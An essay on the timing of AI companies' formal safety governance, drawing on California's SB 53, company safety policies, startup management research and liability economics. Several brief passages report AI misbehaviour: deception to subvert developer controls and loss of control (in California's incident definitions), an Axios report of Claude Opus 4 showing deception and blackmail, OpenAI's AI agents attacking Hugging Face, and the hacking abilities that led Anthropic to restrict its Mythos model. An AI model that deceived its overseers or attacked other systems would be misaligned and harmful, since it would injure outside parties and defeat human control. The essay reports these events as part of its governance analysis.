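# When AI Companies Adopt Formal Safety Governance, and Whether the Timing Matters

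## What formal safety governance is and how its timing is measured

Formal safety governance is the set of written rules, named bodies and assigned powers that a company uses to decide how to handle safety risks. Without it, a company relies on habit and personal judgment, as when a founder decides alone whether a product is ready or a small team settles a concern by talking it over. Young companies mostly work this way. Later, many write rules down, appoint people to check the work and give them some power to object.

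The timing of that step has become a public question for AI companies. Some of them grew from research groups into businesses worth hundreds of billions of dollars in about a decade, and failures of their products can hurt people who never bought them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes corporate safety governance as moving from principles and voluntary commitments toward specific requirements in research, model testing and release decisions. Companies have made that move at different ages and under different pressures.

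Much of the evidence concerns five developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available when they are built.

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a non-profit laboratory in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* recounts.
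- Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has built its reputation on safety; it had 5,300 employees when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and develops the Gemini models.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, develops its own family of models.
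- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok models.

### The forms it takes

A company's ownership structure determines who appoints its directors, what duties they owe, and to whom. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. This duty is loose because the board decides how to weigh those interests, as The Conversation points out. Anthropic has also added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors.

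A board committee is a small group of directors who oversee one subject for the whole board. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats such oversight as a check on senior management and notes that US law has prescribed audit committees for listed companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. OpenAI's board committee for safety, the Safety and Security Committee, became independent under *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

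A safety policy is a company's published document on how it tests frontier models for severe risks and what it does about them. Most are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological or chemical weapon. METR, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities and risks, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that all five companies had one by December 2025. The policies differ in how much they require. In xAI's, for instance, METR found conditions for halting a release but none for halting development.

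An internal review body is a group of staff who examine the evidence on a model and advise on safeguards or release. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, gives this job to a Safety Advisory Group. The group is advisory because it recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them. A board committee oversees leadership's decisions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists whether a body's decisions are binding as one of the basic design choices.

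In an outside audit, people independent of the company check whether it follows its own rules and whether the rules work. Internal auditors do similar work as employees, but they report to the board's audit committee so that the managers they examine do not control them. Without regular independent checks, risk management can become "purely performative", in the words of *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises Jonas Schuett's argument that AI developers have strong reasons to comply only on the surface because pausing development costs so much. Adopting a rule for appearance without changing practice is called symbolic adoption.

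### Three clocks

An adoption is early or late only relative to some starting point. Three starting points are common, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, contains a version of each.

The simplest way to measure timing is by the company's age and size, because anyone with its accounts can check them. *California SB 53* (2025), for example, classes a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

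Timing can also be measured against the capability of a company's models. California uses computing power as a stand-in for capability and counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. Under their safety policies, companies try to measure capability directly through tests, which is harder. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may draw out more. Tests therefore tend to detect capabilities late, and a model can pass a threshold some time before the company's staff know it.

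The third clock starts at the company's first serious incident, and its reading depends on what counts as serious. California sets the bar high. Its list of critical safety incidents covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage from a single event;
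- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to elicit it, to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Suppose an AI system broke into another firm's servers, hurt nobody and did modest damage. Under California's definition, the break-in would count only if it involved deception of that last kind. Most newspaper readers would still call it serious, and by their standard the clock would start months or years sooner.

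The computing and revenue thresholds also trigger different duties. Only a developer that exceeds both must write and publish a full safety framework. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must still publish a basic report on each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days. The legislators wanted to avoid burdening small companies behind the frontier, but they acknowledged in the same text that such companies may pose catastrophic risks later.

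An invented company, Tarnbrook AI, shows how much measurements of timing can differ. It opens in March 2021. In February 2024 it releases a model that can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, though its staff have not tested for this. In September 2024, with 120 employees and modest revenue, it adopts a safety policy and sets up a review body to apply it. In May 2025 a customer uses the model in an attack that injures several people. Revenue passes $500 million during 2026, so Tarnbrook meets California's size test from January 2027.

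| Clock | Event to measure from | Date of event | Adoption in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and size | Company meets the $500 million revenue test | January 2027 | Early by more than two years |
| Capability | Release of the first dangerous model | February 2024 | Late by seven months |
| Incident | First attack that injures people | May 2025 | Early by eight months |

For seven months Tarnbrook sold a dangerous model with no rule for handling it, and it was lucky that nothing went wrong in that time. If the attack had come in June 2024, the same policy, adopted on the same day, would look like a reaction to it. The incident clock therefore reflects luck as well as foresight. The capability clock depends much less on luck, which is a reason to use it even though it is difficult to read.

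Some AI companies have timed safeguards by what their models might be able to do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons.

### Three dates for one structure

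The adoption date is also uncertain, because a structure can have up to three: when a company or government announces it, when it takes legal force, and when it first changes a decision.

With legislation, the gap between announcement and legal force is short and public. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Many corporate promises never become legally binding. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but the motto did not bind the company, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Anthropic calls its current safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), voluntary and covers its duties under laws such as SB 53 in separate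 compliance documents. The policy has announcement and revision dates, but no date on which it as a whole became legally binding.

A company can first use a policy long after announcing it. Anthropic issued its policy on 19 September 2023. About 20 months later, in May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stricter safeguards that the policy calls ASL-3. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported the new classification the same week. Even this date is an uncertain marker of first use. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model needed the safeguards and applied them as a precaution. The policy may also have altered earlier decisions that nobody outside the company heard about.

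OpenAI offers a smaller example of the same gap. In a statement on 9 October 2026, the company said it was committed to embedding outside safety assessors but was still finalising their contracts (reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

Outsiders mostly see a policy's announcement. Companies want people to read their new policies, but a release delayed by a month after an argument in a review meeting leaves little trace. Databases have the same limitation. AGORA, a public collection of AI laws and policies, has a field for the date a document was "enacted". For Anthropic's (2024) policy, that date is 15 October 2024, which Anthropic's own changelog identifies as the date of version 2.0, more than a year after the original. For OpenAI's (2023) first Preparedness Framework, AGORA gives 18 December 2023 as the date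 of both proposal and enactment. A researcher could only guess whether either company's practice changed on the date recorded.

California law also leaves gaps in the public record. It lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and it exempts incident reports and risk assessments of internally used models from public records requests. From January 2027, the state will issue an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes, but its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

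Companies sometimes disclose a changed decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company has held back to meet its safety standards. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would restrict access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. It is harder to tell whether a governance structure caused the decision. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between Anthropic's trust and its founders had helped the company delay Mythos, and added that they felt ahead of their competitors at the time. Founders who felt ahead might have delayed the model even without the trust.

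### Early, reactive and mandated adoption

Adoption is early when a company puts a structure in place before the risk it addresses has caused harm or a crisis at that company. This definition uses the incident clock, so Tarnbrook's policy qualifies, though the reservation about its seven unguarded months still applies. Adoption is reactive when the structure answers an incident, a scandal or an internal crisis. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then rebuilt the systems that contain its models during training and cut them off from the live internet. Adoption is mandated when a company acts because a law, contract or public pledge sets a date. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it keeps the older Preparedness Framework alongside it as its own approach.

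These labels can overlap because "early" describes when a company acted and "mandated" describes why. For example, a company that obeys a law before anything has gone wrong is both.

The causes behind a single structure can be just as mixed, as with OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2023) described the framework as under development on 26 October, in an update for the UK government's AI Safety Summit on the voluntary commitments it had made in July. OpenAI's directors later dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company took him back within days. The framework was already under way before this crisis, although its publication four weeks after the dismissal could make it look reactive. In the December text, OpenAI ties the framework to the July commitments and credits other organisations for publishing similar policies. The pledge, the summit and the example of others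 all influenced the framework before the crisis. The crisis may have shaped the final version, but the published documents do not show whether it did.

Companies' own reports can also obscure why they adopted a safety measure. OpenAI (2025) listed its Safety Advisory Group and its board committee in an update on its voluntary commitments, which makes both bodies look like results of those commitments, whatever prompted them. Legislators sometimes require what companies already do. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, and then required them. A framework from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore read alike but have different origins. Distinguishing them requires evidence from before the announcement, such as a draft, an earlier pledge or the account of someone who was there.

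## When startups adopt formal rules, and whether adopting early helps them

Announcements rarely reveal why an AI company adopted a structure when it did. Researchers who study startups have been able to interview founders, finance chiefs and other managers about which rules their companies adopted, when, and why. Most of these rules are ordinary, such as budgets, project milestones and job descriptions. But each study covers dozens of companies, enough to compare early adopters with late ones, and five frontier developers are too few for that. Most of the studies use the simplest measure of timing, the company's age.

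### Why growth creates a demand for rules

A company of ten people has 45 possible pairs of colleagues, but a company of 100 has 4,950, too many for anyone to keep track of what they have all agreed. In *Evolution and Revolution as Organizations Grow*, Greiner (1972) built a five-phase model of company growth around this kind of problem.

In the first phase, technical or entrepreneurial founders focus on making and selling a product, and their staff talk to each other often and informally. As the company grows, it has too many employees to manage through conversation, the newer ones lack the early team's dedication, and raising more capital requires proper financial controls. Founders tend to dislike management and keep managing informally until the company reaches what Greiner called a crisis of leadership. Companies that survive it usually appoint a strong business manager, who introduces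 budgets, work standards and a hierarchy of job titles.

Each solution in the model eventually causes the next problem. Central direction frustrates junior managers who know the markets better than their bosses, so top executives delegate. They then lose control and respond with formal planning, companywide reviews and a large headquarters staff. In time the procedures matter more than the problems they were meant to solve, which creates a "red-tape crisis", and the company turns to teamwork and simpler systems.

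A company can also formalise too soon. An older version of the article, Greiner (1994), opens with a small research company that chose a structure too complicated and formal for its age and size. It floundered for several years until a larger company bought it. Greiner left this example out of the version *Harvard Business Review* republished in 1998.

The pace of these changes depends on the industry. In a fast-growing market, companies have to hire quickly and so need new structures sooner. Easy profits delay change because a company in a prosperous industry can make serious errors and still report good results. A frontier AI developer may face both effects, since it hires quickly while investors' money covers the cost of its mistakes.

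Greiner drew the model from case histories and did not test whether companies that formalise sooner do better. In a commentary for the 1998 republication, he wrote that a phase can last from 3 to 15 years and conceded that the phases overlap more than he had first suggested. He added that most companies fail in the first phase.

How bureaucratic a company becomes depends on how much formality its founders want, as well as on its size. The best evidence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley from the mid-1990s. In *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) used the project's early data on 100 firms to trace how the firms' employment systems began and changed.

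The project's researchers asked each founder whether he or she had started with an organisational model in mind, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. In 1999, Baron, Burton and Hannan reported that the founder's original model strongly predicted how much administration a firm had by the time of the interviews, while the current chief executive's model did not predict it at all. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (2006), Hannan, Baron and colleagues took this result as a sign of path dependence, meaning that early choices constrain later ones. The result also eased the worry that interviewees had adjusted their stories to fit the current company, because the chief executives' answers should then have matched it better than the founders' memories did.

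### Budgets, finance chiefs and growth

Antonio Davila and George Foster, both then at Stanford, measured when startups adopt management control systems, the formal tools managers use to plan, track and correct work. Davila (2005), in *An exploratory study on the emergence of management control systems*, called adopting these systems a key element in managing the tension that growth puts on young firms.

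In *Management accounting systems adoption decisions*, Davila and Foster (2005) studied 78 startups that were less than ten years old and came from technical and non-technical industries. Companies seldom publish details about these systems, so they gathered the data through questionnaires and interviews with about 200 executives, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Rigoglioso, 2005). On average, a company adopted its first operating budget 1.48 years after its founding, and a cash budget soon after. Tools for monitoring results, such as comparisons of actual spending with the budget, came three or more years after founding. Formal controls on product development, partnerships and marketing came later still.

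Davila and Foster (2007), in *Management control systems in early-stage startup companies*, widened the count to 46 systems in eight categories and found a similar order. Financial planning was the most common category early on, followed by planning for staff and strategy, while financial evaluation typically came later. These companies therefore had formal plans well before they had a formal way to check whether they had carried them out. A safety policy resembles such a plan, with an outside audit as the check. If AI companies adopt the two in the same order, a young company with a published policy may still be years from any regular test of whether it follows that policy.

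Startups with venture capital adopted budgets sooner than those with individual backers. Foster says in Rigoglioso's article that this is because managers want to be sure nobody abuses the money and venture capitalists encourage such controls. Companies with experienced chief executives and those with more employees also adopted budgets sooner.

Hiring a finance manager also seemed to speed up adoption. Foster called this the "import-in" approach, in which a company hires someone who already knows how to build the missing system. But Davila and Foster's 2005 paper found that much the same factors led companies to hire a finance manager as to adopt a budget: an experienced chief executive, venture capital, a larger staff and the chief executive's beliefs about such systems. Once the analysis allowed for this, the timing of the hire no longer predicted the timing of the budget. A chief executive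 who wants financial discipline probably gets both the manager and the budget, so the hire may be more a sign of that wish than a separate cause. The same caution applies to an AI company that appoints a head of safety early.

The companies that adopted budgets faster also grew faster. Headcount rose significantly around the time of adoption, and according to Rigoglioso, early adopters had larger and quicker increases in valuation between funding rounds. Foster said the researchers could not prove whether growth led companies to adopt systems or the reverse, though he believed both were happening. He argued that managers of young companies can rarely predict exactly when growth will come. Since growth tended to follow within a year of adoption, he thought it likely that the systems contributed to it.

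That argument is reasonable but incomplete. A manager who cannot predict the month when sales will take off may still know that a funding round is about to close or a large customer is about to sign. Either event would lead to both a budget and rapid hiring.

In a working paper on the same companies, *Startup firms' growth, management control systems adoption and performance*, Davila and Foster (2005) tried to separate the effect of growth on adoption from the effect of adoption on growth by estimating them together. They found a positive link in both directions. The estimates support Foster's view but don't settle the matter, because they depend on assumptions about which outside factors affect only growth or only adoption. Davila and Foster also found that chief executives who had adopted fewer systems had shorter tenures. Investors may have replaced founders who would not formalise, or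 struggling companies may have lacked both systems and job security.

Such surveys also tend to miss companies that failed early, including any that spent their first months on paperwork instead of finding customers. A review of 46 studies published by Frankfurt School, a German business school, suggests that the costs of control systems might outweigh their benefits in the early stages, but that companies need a suitable structure as they grow. The research therefore gives some support to adopting budgets before growth makes them urgent, but it does not show that adopting them as early as possible is best.

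### Why companies adopted, and how they performed

Timing may matter partly because of what prompts adoption. In *Reasons for management control systems adoption*, Davila, Foster and Li (2009) studied what prompted 69 young companies, mostly in information technology and biotechnology, to adopt formal systems. They focused on seven systems for managing product development, including project milestones, project budgets, reports comparing progress with the plan, and a process for choosing projects. They questioned the chief executive, the financial officer and the business development manager at each company, and traced each system back to the point of adoption.

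The table lists the six reasons they found, with the results for on-time product development. It follows the summary in *Manager's background improves control system performance*, published in IESE Insight by the Spanish business school where Davila worked.

| Reason | What prompted adoption | On-time development |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A joint venture or similar deal required more transparency | Worse than companies without formal systems |
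| Legitimacy | The company wanted to look credible to customers and investors | Worse than companies without formal systems |
| Manager's background | A new manager brought in systems he or she already knew | Best of the six |
| Need to focus | The company had a particular need, such as coordinating scattered staff | Worse than companies without formal systems |
| Chaos | Something failed or went unexpectedly wrong | Worst of the six |
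| Learning | Staff gradually turned their routines into rules | No worse than companies without formal systems |

Adopting a system in response to "chaos" is reactive adoption, and adopting one because a contract requires it is mandated adoption. A company that adopts a system to look credible runs some risk of symbolic adoption, though the study does not show that practice stayed the same in these cases.

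Companies' reasons for adopting formal systems had little to do with how quickly they adopted them. The one clear difference was that companies adopted systems significantly faster when a manager's background was the reason than when they were seeking legitimacy. IESE Insight offers two explanations for the weak link. Crises and joint ventures may occur more or less at random, so neither would reliably come first. The sample may also have been too small, since spreading 69 companies over six reasons and a group without formal systems would leave about ten in each category for any one system.

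The results for punctuality are more striking. They could mean that rules written after a crisis are bad. A company in trouble may design a system in a hurry, and IESE Insight suggests that such companies lacked the right information at the time. By contrast, a manager who has used milestones at two previous employers knows which ones people ignore.

But companies that adopt rules after a failure may already have been performing worse than those that adopt them earlier. Suppose one startup finishes eight projects in ten on time, hires an experienced head of product who introduces milestones, and continues to finish eight in ten. Another finishes four in ten, adopts the same milestones after a disastrous launch, and improves to six. A researcher who compares them afterwards will find that the reactive adopter does worse, even though the milestones helped only that company. The good record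 of systems introduced by experienced managers may also have other causes. Well-run companies find it easier to recruit such managers, and a good manager may improve punctuality in ways unrelated to the new system.

The comparison with informal companies suggests that differences of this kind played a part. For four of the six reasons for adoption, companies with formal systems were less punctual than companies without them. If the systems caused this, most of these companies would have done better without them. IESE Insight more plausibly suggests that these companies adopted systems because informal methods were no longer enough, and that they were still learning to use them. Comparing each company's punctuality before and after adoption would help show whether the problem lay with the company or the system. Without that comparison, the study offers stronger evidence that reactive adopters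 are in a worse position than it does that they would have been fine if they had adopted the same rules earlier.

### Starting formal and becoming formal later

The startups that Davila and Foster studied mostly began informally and added rules as they grew. Founders could instead build in some formality from the start. However, Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker argued in an influential 1961 theory that companies in fast-changing industries do better with "organic" structures, in which roles are loose and people adjust to each other, than with "mechanistic" ones, which have fixed roles and procedures.

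Sine, Mitsuhashi and Kirsch (2006), in *Revisiting Burns and Stalker*, tested this theory on new internet ventures between 1996 and 2001, when the industry was highly unsettled. They suspected it would not hold for new companies. Unlike established firms, which may have too much structure, new ones have hardly any, and their members must work out who does what while also trying to find customers. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe called this handicap the "liability of newness".

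Sine and colleagues found, as they had suspected, that ventures performed better when their founding teams had more formal roles, more specialised roles and more administration. In the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Faculty Research Profile: David Kirsch*, Kirsch said that more structure and more defined roles early on were "correlated with better performance over time", and that most entrepreneurs spend very little time organising internally. Experienced founders may both define their roles clearly and run better companies, so here too the structure may not have caused the better performance. Still, the study weakens the claim that a young company in a turbulent industry must stay informal to survive.

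The Stanford project also provides evidence about what happens when a company later changes its approach. Hannan and colleagues classified companies by their founders' answers to three questions, and found five common combinations of answers. The questions were what would keep employees at the company, how the company would select them, and how it would coordinate their work.

- In the star model, the company recruits people for their long-term potential, offers them challenging work and trusts them to follow professional norms.
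- In the engineering model, it hires people for their skills, offers interesting work and relies on colleagues to keep each other in line.
- In the commitment model, it looks for people who fit in and relies on their attachment to the company and to each other.
- In the bureaucracy model, it hires for skills and offers interesting work, but coordinates people through formal procedures.
- In the autocracy model, it pays people for their labour and supervises them directly.

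The engineering and bureaucracy models differ only in how people coordinate their work, so a company that moves from the first to the second replaces informal control by colleagues with formal procedure. Of 156 companies, only 8 had founders with a bureaucratic model, but by the time of the interviews 26 had a chief executive with one, and 12 of those 26 companies had started with the engineering model.

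Hannan and colleagues tracked 154 companies until June 2001 and counted 28 failures, which included closures, disappearances and sales that observers described as unsuccessful. Companies that had changed their model were about three times as likely to fail in any given month as similar companies that had kept theirs. Hiring an outside chief executive made no clear difference by itself. A change of model did not noticeably affect a company's chance of listing on the stock market. Among the 42 companies that later listed, market value grew about 5% a month more slowly after a change of model if the company had not also hired an outside chief executive. Over three years, that would compound to a nearly sixfold gap.

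The researchers' explanation is that employees join expecting the company to treat them a certain way and feel betrayed when that changes. They suggest the betrayal is worse when the leaders who made the promise also break it. In the share price data, companies that changed both the model and the chief executive lost somewhat less value than those that changed only the model.

These results do not show that formalising is riskier than other kinds of change. Hannan and colleagues tested whether particular switches, such as engineering to bureaucracy, helped or harmed companies, and found no reliable effects. They also did not know exactly when each company changed its model. In a second article for Stanford's business school, Rigoglioso (2007) reports that some startups introduced tighter controls under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short, and that companies often changed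 how they managed employees to cut costs. Such companies may already have been close to failure when they changed. However, Hannan's team measured the change before any of the failures they counted, and earlier work by the project found that a change of model still predicted higher staff turnover after allowing for layoffs and financial turmoil.

Hannan told Rigoglioso that bureaucratic models work better as a company grows, but that moving to one from a star or commitment model is dangerous. He also said that bureaucratic companies had some of the highest failure rates. The 2006 figures do not clearly support that claim, since the failure rate of companies founded on the bureaucratic model was statistically indistinguishable from that of companies founded on the engineering model.

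Adding a rule is a smaller change than switching to a new organizational model. A startup can adopt a budget while its engineers keep working together as before, which may be why early budgets accompany growth while changes of model accompany failure. Safety governance includes both kinds of change. Requiring a test before each release leaves most working relationships as they were. Creating a committee that can overrule researchers who used to settle safety questions among themselves comes closer to a move from an engineering model to a bureaucratic one. If the Silicon Valley pattern holds for AI companies, founders who want such a committee have a business reason to create it while the company is small, before employees come to expect something else.

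### AI startups and their ethics principles

Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI development*, extended this kind of research to AI companies by surveying AI startups around the world from January to March 2021. They asked whether each startup had a set of ethical AI principles. Such principles usually deal with biased data, privacy and unfair results, so they overlap only partly with frontier developers' safety policies, which address severe risks. On average, the companies were about four years old and had 36 employees, and almost half had fewer than 11.

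Of the 160 startups in the main analysis, 93 (58%) had principles. At the time, few laws other than privacy rules required anything of the kind. About 75% of startups with more than 50 employees had principles, compared with 60% of smaller ones.

Two kinds of experience predicted adoption better than size did. Startups that worked with another technology firm to get access to data were about 23 percentage points more likely to have principles. Bessen and colleagues suggest that large technology firms may prefer partners that have principles because this limits their own liability, or may pass on their norms to the startups they work with. Startups that had already created a job, moved resources or deleted data to comply with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, were about 24 points more likely to have principles. Perhaps a company that has already assigned someone to compliance finds the next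 set of rules easier to write.

The survey offers little support for the idea that investors push AI startups toward ethics rules the way venture capitalists seem to push startups toward budgets. The working paper's abstract lists funding from institutional investors after the seed stage among the factors that made principles more likely. But when the researchers tested that factor alone, startups with such funding were about 25 percentage points less likely to have principles. The abstract's claim seems to come from startups that had both this funding and money raised before the end of 2019, and even their estimated rate is below that of startups with neither. In *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), the version published that July, the abstract no longer lists funding as a predictor.

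The survey also covered whether startups had made sacrifices because of their principles. Of the 93 startups with principles, 37 had turned down business, 33 had stopped using some of their training data, and 10 had dismissed an employee. More than half reported at least one of these, and some reported more than one.

A startup in that second group may have adopted its principles for show, or it may never have faced a conflict. An eight-person company that sells crop forecasts could go years without a customer it should refuse. Some respondents may also have chosen the survey's "I don't know" option. The principles may not have caused the reported costs, either. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that a company might have dropped the data or the customer anyway.

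Startups that shared data with technology firms were 23 percentage points more likely than others to have turned down business because of their principles. Part of that gap exists because more of the data-sharing startups had principles to act on.

Adoption also seems to have been lower where rules would have restricted the business more. Startups without principles were more likely to call data the most important resource in their market, and 45 of the 58 startups that the researchers counted as having no policy used neural networks, which typically need very large amounts of data. Bessen and colleagues suggest that companies using neural networks may care more about getting data than about ethics. If the pattern is real, the startups that most needed a rule were among the least likely to have one, perhaps because a rule against using certain data is easier to accept for a company that hardly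 needs that data.

Only 6% of the companies contacted had replied, and those that took ethics seriously may have been more willing to answer. A later, larger round had a similar result. Impink (2024), in *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development*, reported 376 responses (a rate of 8%) and found that 59% of the startups had principles. Having a policy was not linked to increased funding, and Impink called it a weak signal. Costly actions, such as dropping data or refusing business, were associated with more funding. Investors may reward startups that act on their principles, or well-funded startups may be better able to afford such actions.

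Neither round can show whether early adoption helps, because the researchers asked whether a company had principles, not when it adopted them. The survey is mainly useful here for showing the gap between having a rule and making sacrifices to follow it, which studies that record only the date of adoption cannot detect.

### What growth, survival and punctuality leave out

The startup studies measure success by revenue, headcount, market value, survival and on-time delivery. Those measures suit a budget, which is meant to help the company do well, but a safety rule may have to make the company do worse for a while. Suppose an AI developer finds in testing that a new model can help people make a biological weapon, and delays the release by four months to add safeguards. In a study like that of Davila and colleagues, the delay would count as poor performance. A competitor that skipped the test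 and released on schedule would look well managed, and the data would not include any harm to people outside the company.

Survival seems closer to safety, since a bad enough accident could destroy a company, but the samples are far too small to detect such rare risks. The failure analysis by Hannan and colleagues covers 8,657 months of company life, or about 721 years. That was enough to detect a threefold difference in ordinary business failure, which happened 28 times. But if an accident happened once in every 1,000 company-years among companies that adopt safety rules early, and three times as often among those that adopt them late, researchers would expect 0.7 accidents in 721 company-years of early adopters and about two in the same number of years of late adopters. They could easily see one accident in either group, so they couldn't tell the two apart.

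## How the timing changes when a company's failure harms outsiders

A startup that adopts its first budget too late may go bankrupt, and most of the loss then falls on its owners, staff and lenders, so they have good reason to get the date right. When a company runs reactors, makes toxic chemicals or trains frontier models, its failure can also cause external harm, meaning losses to people outside those groups. The best date for such a company to adopt formal safety governance may be far too late for everyone else.

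### Harm that a company cannot pay for

One remedy is for courts to make a company compensate everyone it injures, which gives its owners a reason to prevent the harm. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay in full what a court orders, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this changes the party's behaviour.

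In his simplest example, a person with assets of $30,000 might cause an accident that makes him liable for $100,000. He can lose only what he has, so he treats the accident as if it would cost $30,000. Firms face the same limit. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely.

Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the harm an accident causes and y the company's assets. More care lowers p(x), but each extra dollar lowers it by less. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. Suppose the company faces strict liability, meaning it must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. If it is indifferent to risk and y is smaller than L, it will minimise x + p(x)y instead. A dollar of care then saves the company less than it saves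 society, so the company stops spending sooner, and if it has few enough assets, it spends nothing.

The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, taking care only makes it less likely that the company will have to pay. Shavell found that companies under a negligence rule start taking proper care while their assets are still smaller than the harm they could do, although very poor companies ignore the standard.

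Insurance could also help, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would go toward losses he would never have had to pay. Governments can make cover compulsory, as most US states do for drivers. This works well when insurers can see how careful a customer is and set the price accordingly, but it may make customers less careful when insurers cannot. For example, a utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover no longer risks its own money, so it may skip extra inspections or better staff training. Compulsory cover and minimum-asset rules can also shut out small companies whose work would have done more good than harm. Shavell (2005) examined this drawback further in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

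Safety governance is hard for insurers to assess because they find equipment easier to check than behaviour. An insurer can count the sprinklers in a warehouse, but it would struggle to learn whether an AI company's review body would object to a release the chief executive wanted, unless an outside auditor had watched the body at work.

Shavell also considered making other parties liable, such as a parent company that controls the one at fault, and prosecuting people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit. Direct regulation avoids the problem of limited assets, since a company must take the required steps before it may operate. But the quality of the rules depends on what the regulator knows, and a company that obeys them pays nothing for the harm it still causes.

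### An illustration of how long a company waits

The same reasoning applies to when a company adopts a safeguard. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose that safety governance costs a company c a year and prevents a share r of its failures. The yearly chance of a failure, p, doubles every d years as the company's products become more powerful. A failure costs the company W and leaves outsiders with a loss of E after the company has paid what it can. Governance saves the company an expected r·p·W a year, so the company adopts it when r·p·W exceeds c. Society bears both losses, so adoption is worthwhile for society when r·p·(W + E) exceeds c.

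Society's saving is always larger than the company's by a factor of (W + E)/W, or 1 + E/W. The company therefore waits until p has grown by that factor beyond the level at which society would have acted. Since p doubles every d years, the delay is:

delay = d × log₂(1 + E/W)

Let c be $50 million, r 0.5, d one year, W $10 billion and E $90 billion, with a 0.1% chance of failure in year 0.

| Year | Yearly chance of failure | Company's expected saving | Society's expected saving |
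|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | $5 million | $50 million |
| 1 | 0.2% | $10 million | $100 million |
| 2 | 0.4% | $20 million | $200 million |
| 3 | 0.8% | $40 million | $400 million |
| 4 | 1.6% | $80 million | $800 million |

For society, governance is worth its $50 million cost from year 0, but the company's own saving reaches $50 million only after about 3.3 years, when the chance of failure is 1% a year.

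Waiting is profitable for the company because, over the 3.3 years, it avoids about $166 million in governance costs and accepts about $65 million in expected losses. Outsiders bear about $580 million in expected losses over the same period. The chance of a preventable failure in that time is about 0.65%, so the company would almost certainly look as though it had judged the date well.

Neither c nor r appears in the formula for the delay, so cheaper or more effective governance brings both dates forward by the same amount. A slower rise in risk makes the delay longer. If p doubled every two years, the company would be 6.6 years late. In both cases, it would adopt at ten times the level of risk that justified adoption.

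A richer company can pay for more of the harm it does. The next table holds the total harm at $100 billion and assumes courts make the company pay for as much of that harm as it can afford.

| Company pays (W) | Outsiders bear (E) | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $99 billion | 6.6 years |
| $10 billion | $90 billion | 3.3 years |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | 1 year |
| $100 billion | Nothing | None |

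Even AI companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars may adopt governance late, because as a company grows, its products reach more people and may become more dangerous. If W and E both rise tenfold, the delay stays the same. W also depends on whether victims can win in court. After an attack with a biological weapon, they might need to prove that one company's model gave the attackers decisive help. If they could not, the company might lose only some customers, and W would be small however rich the company was.

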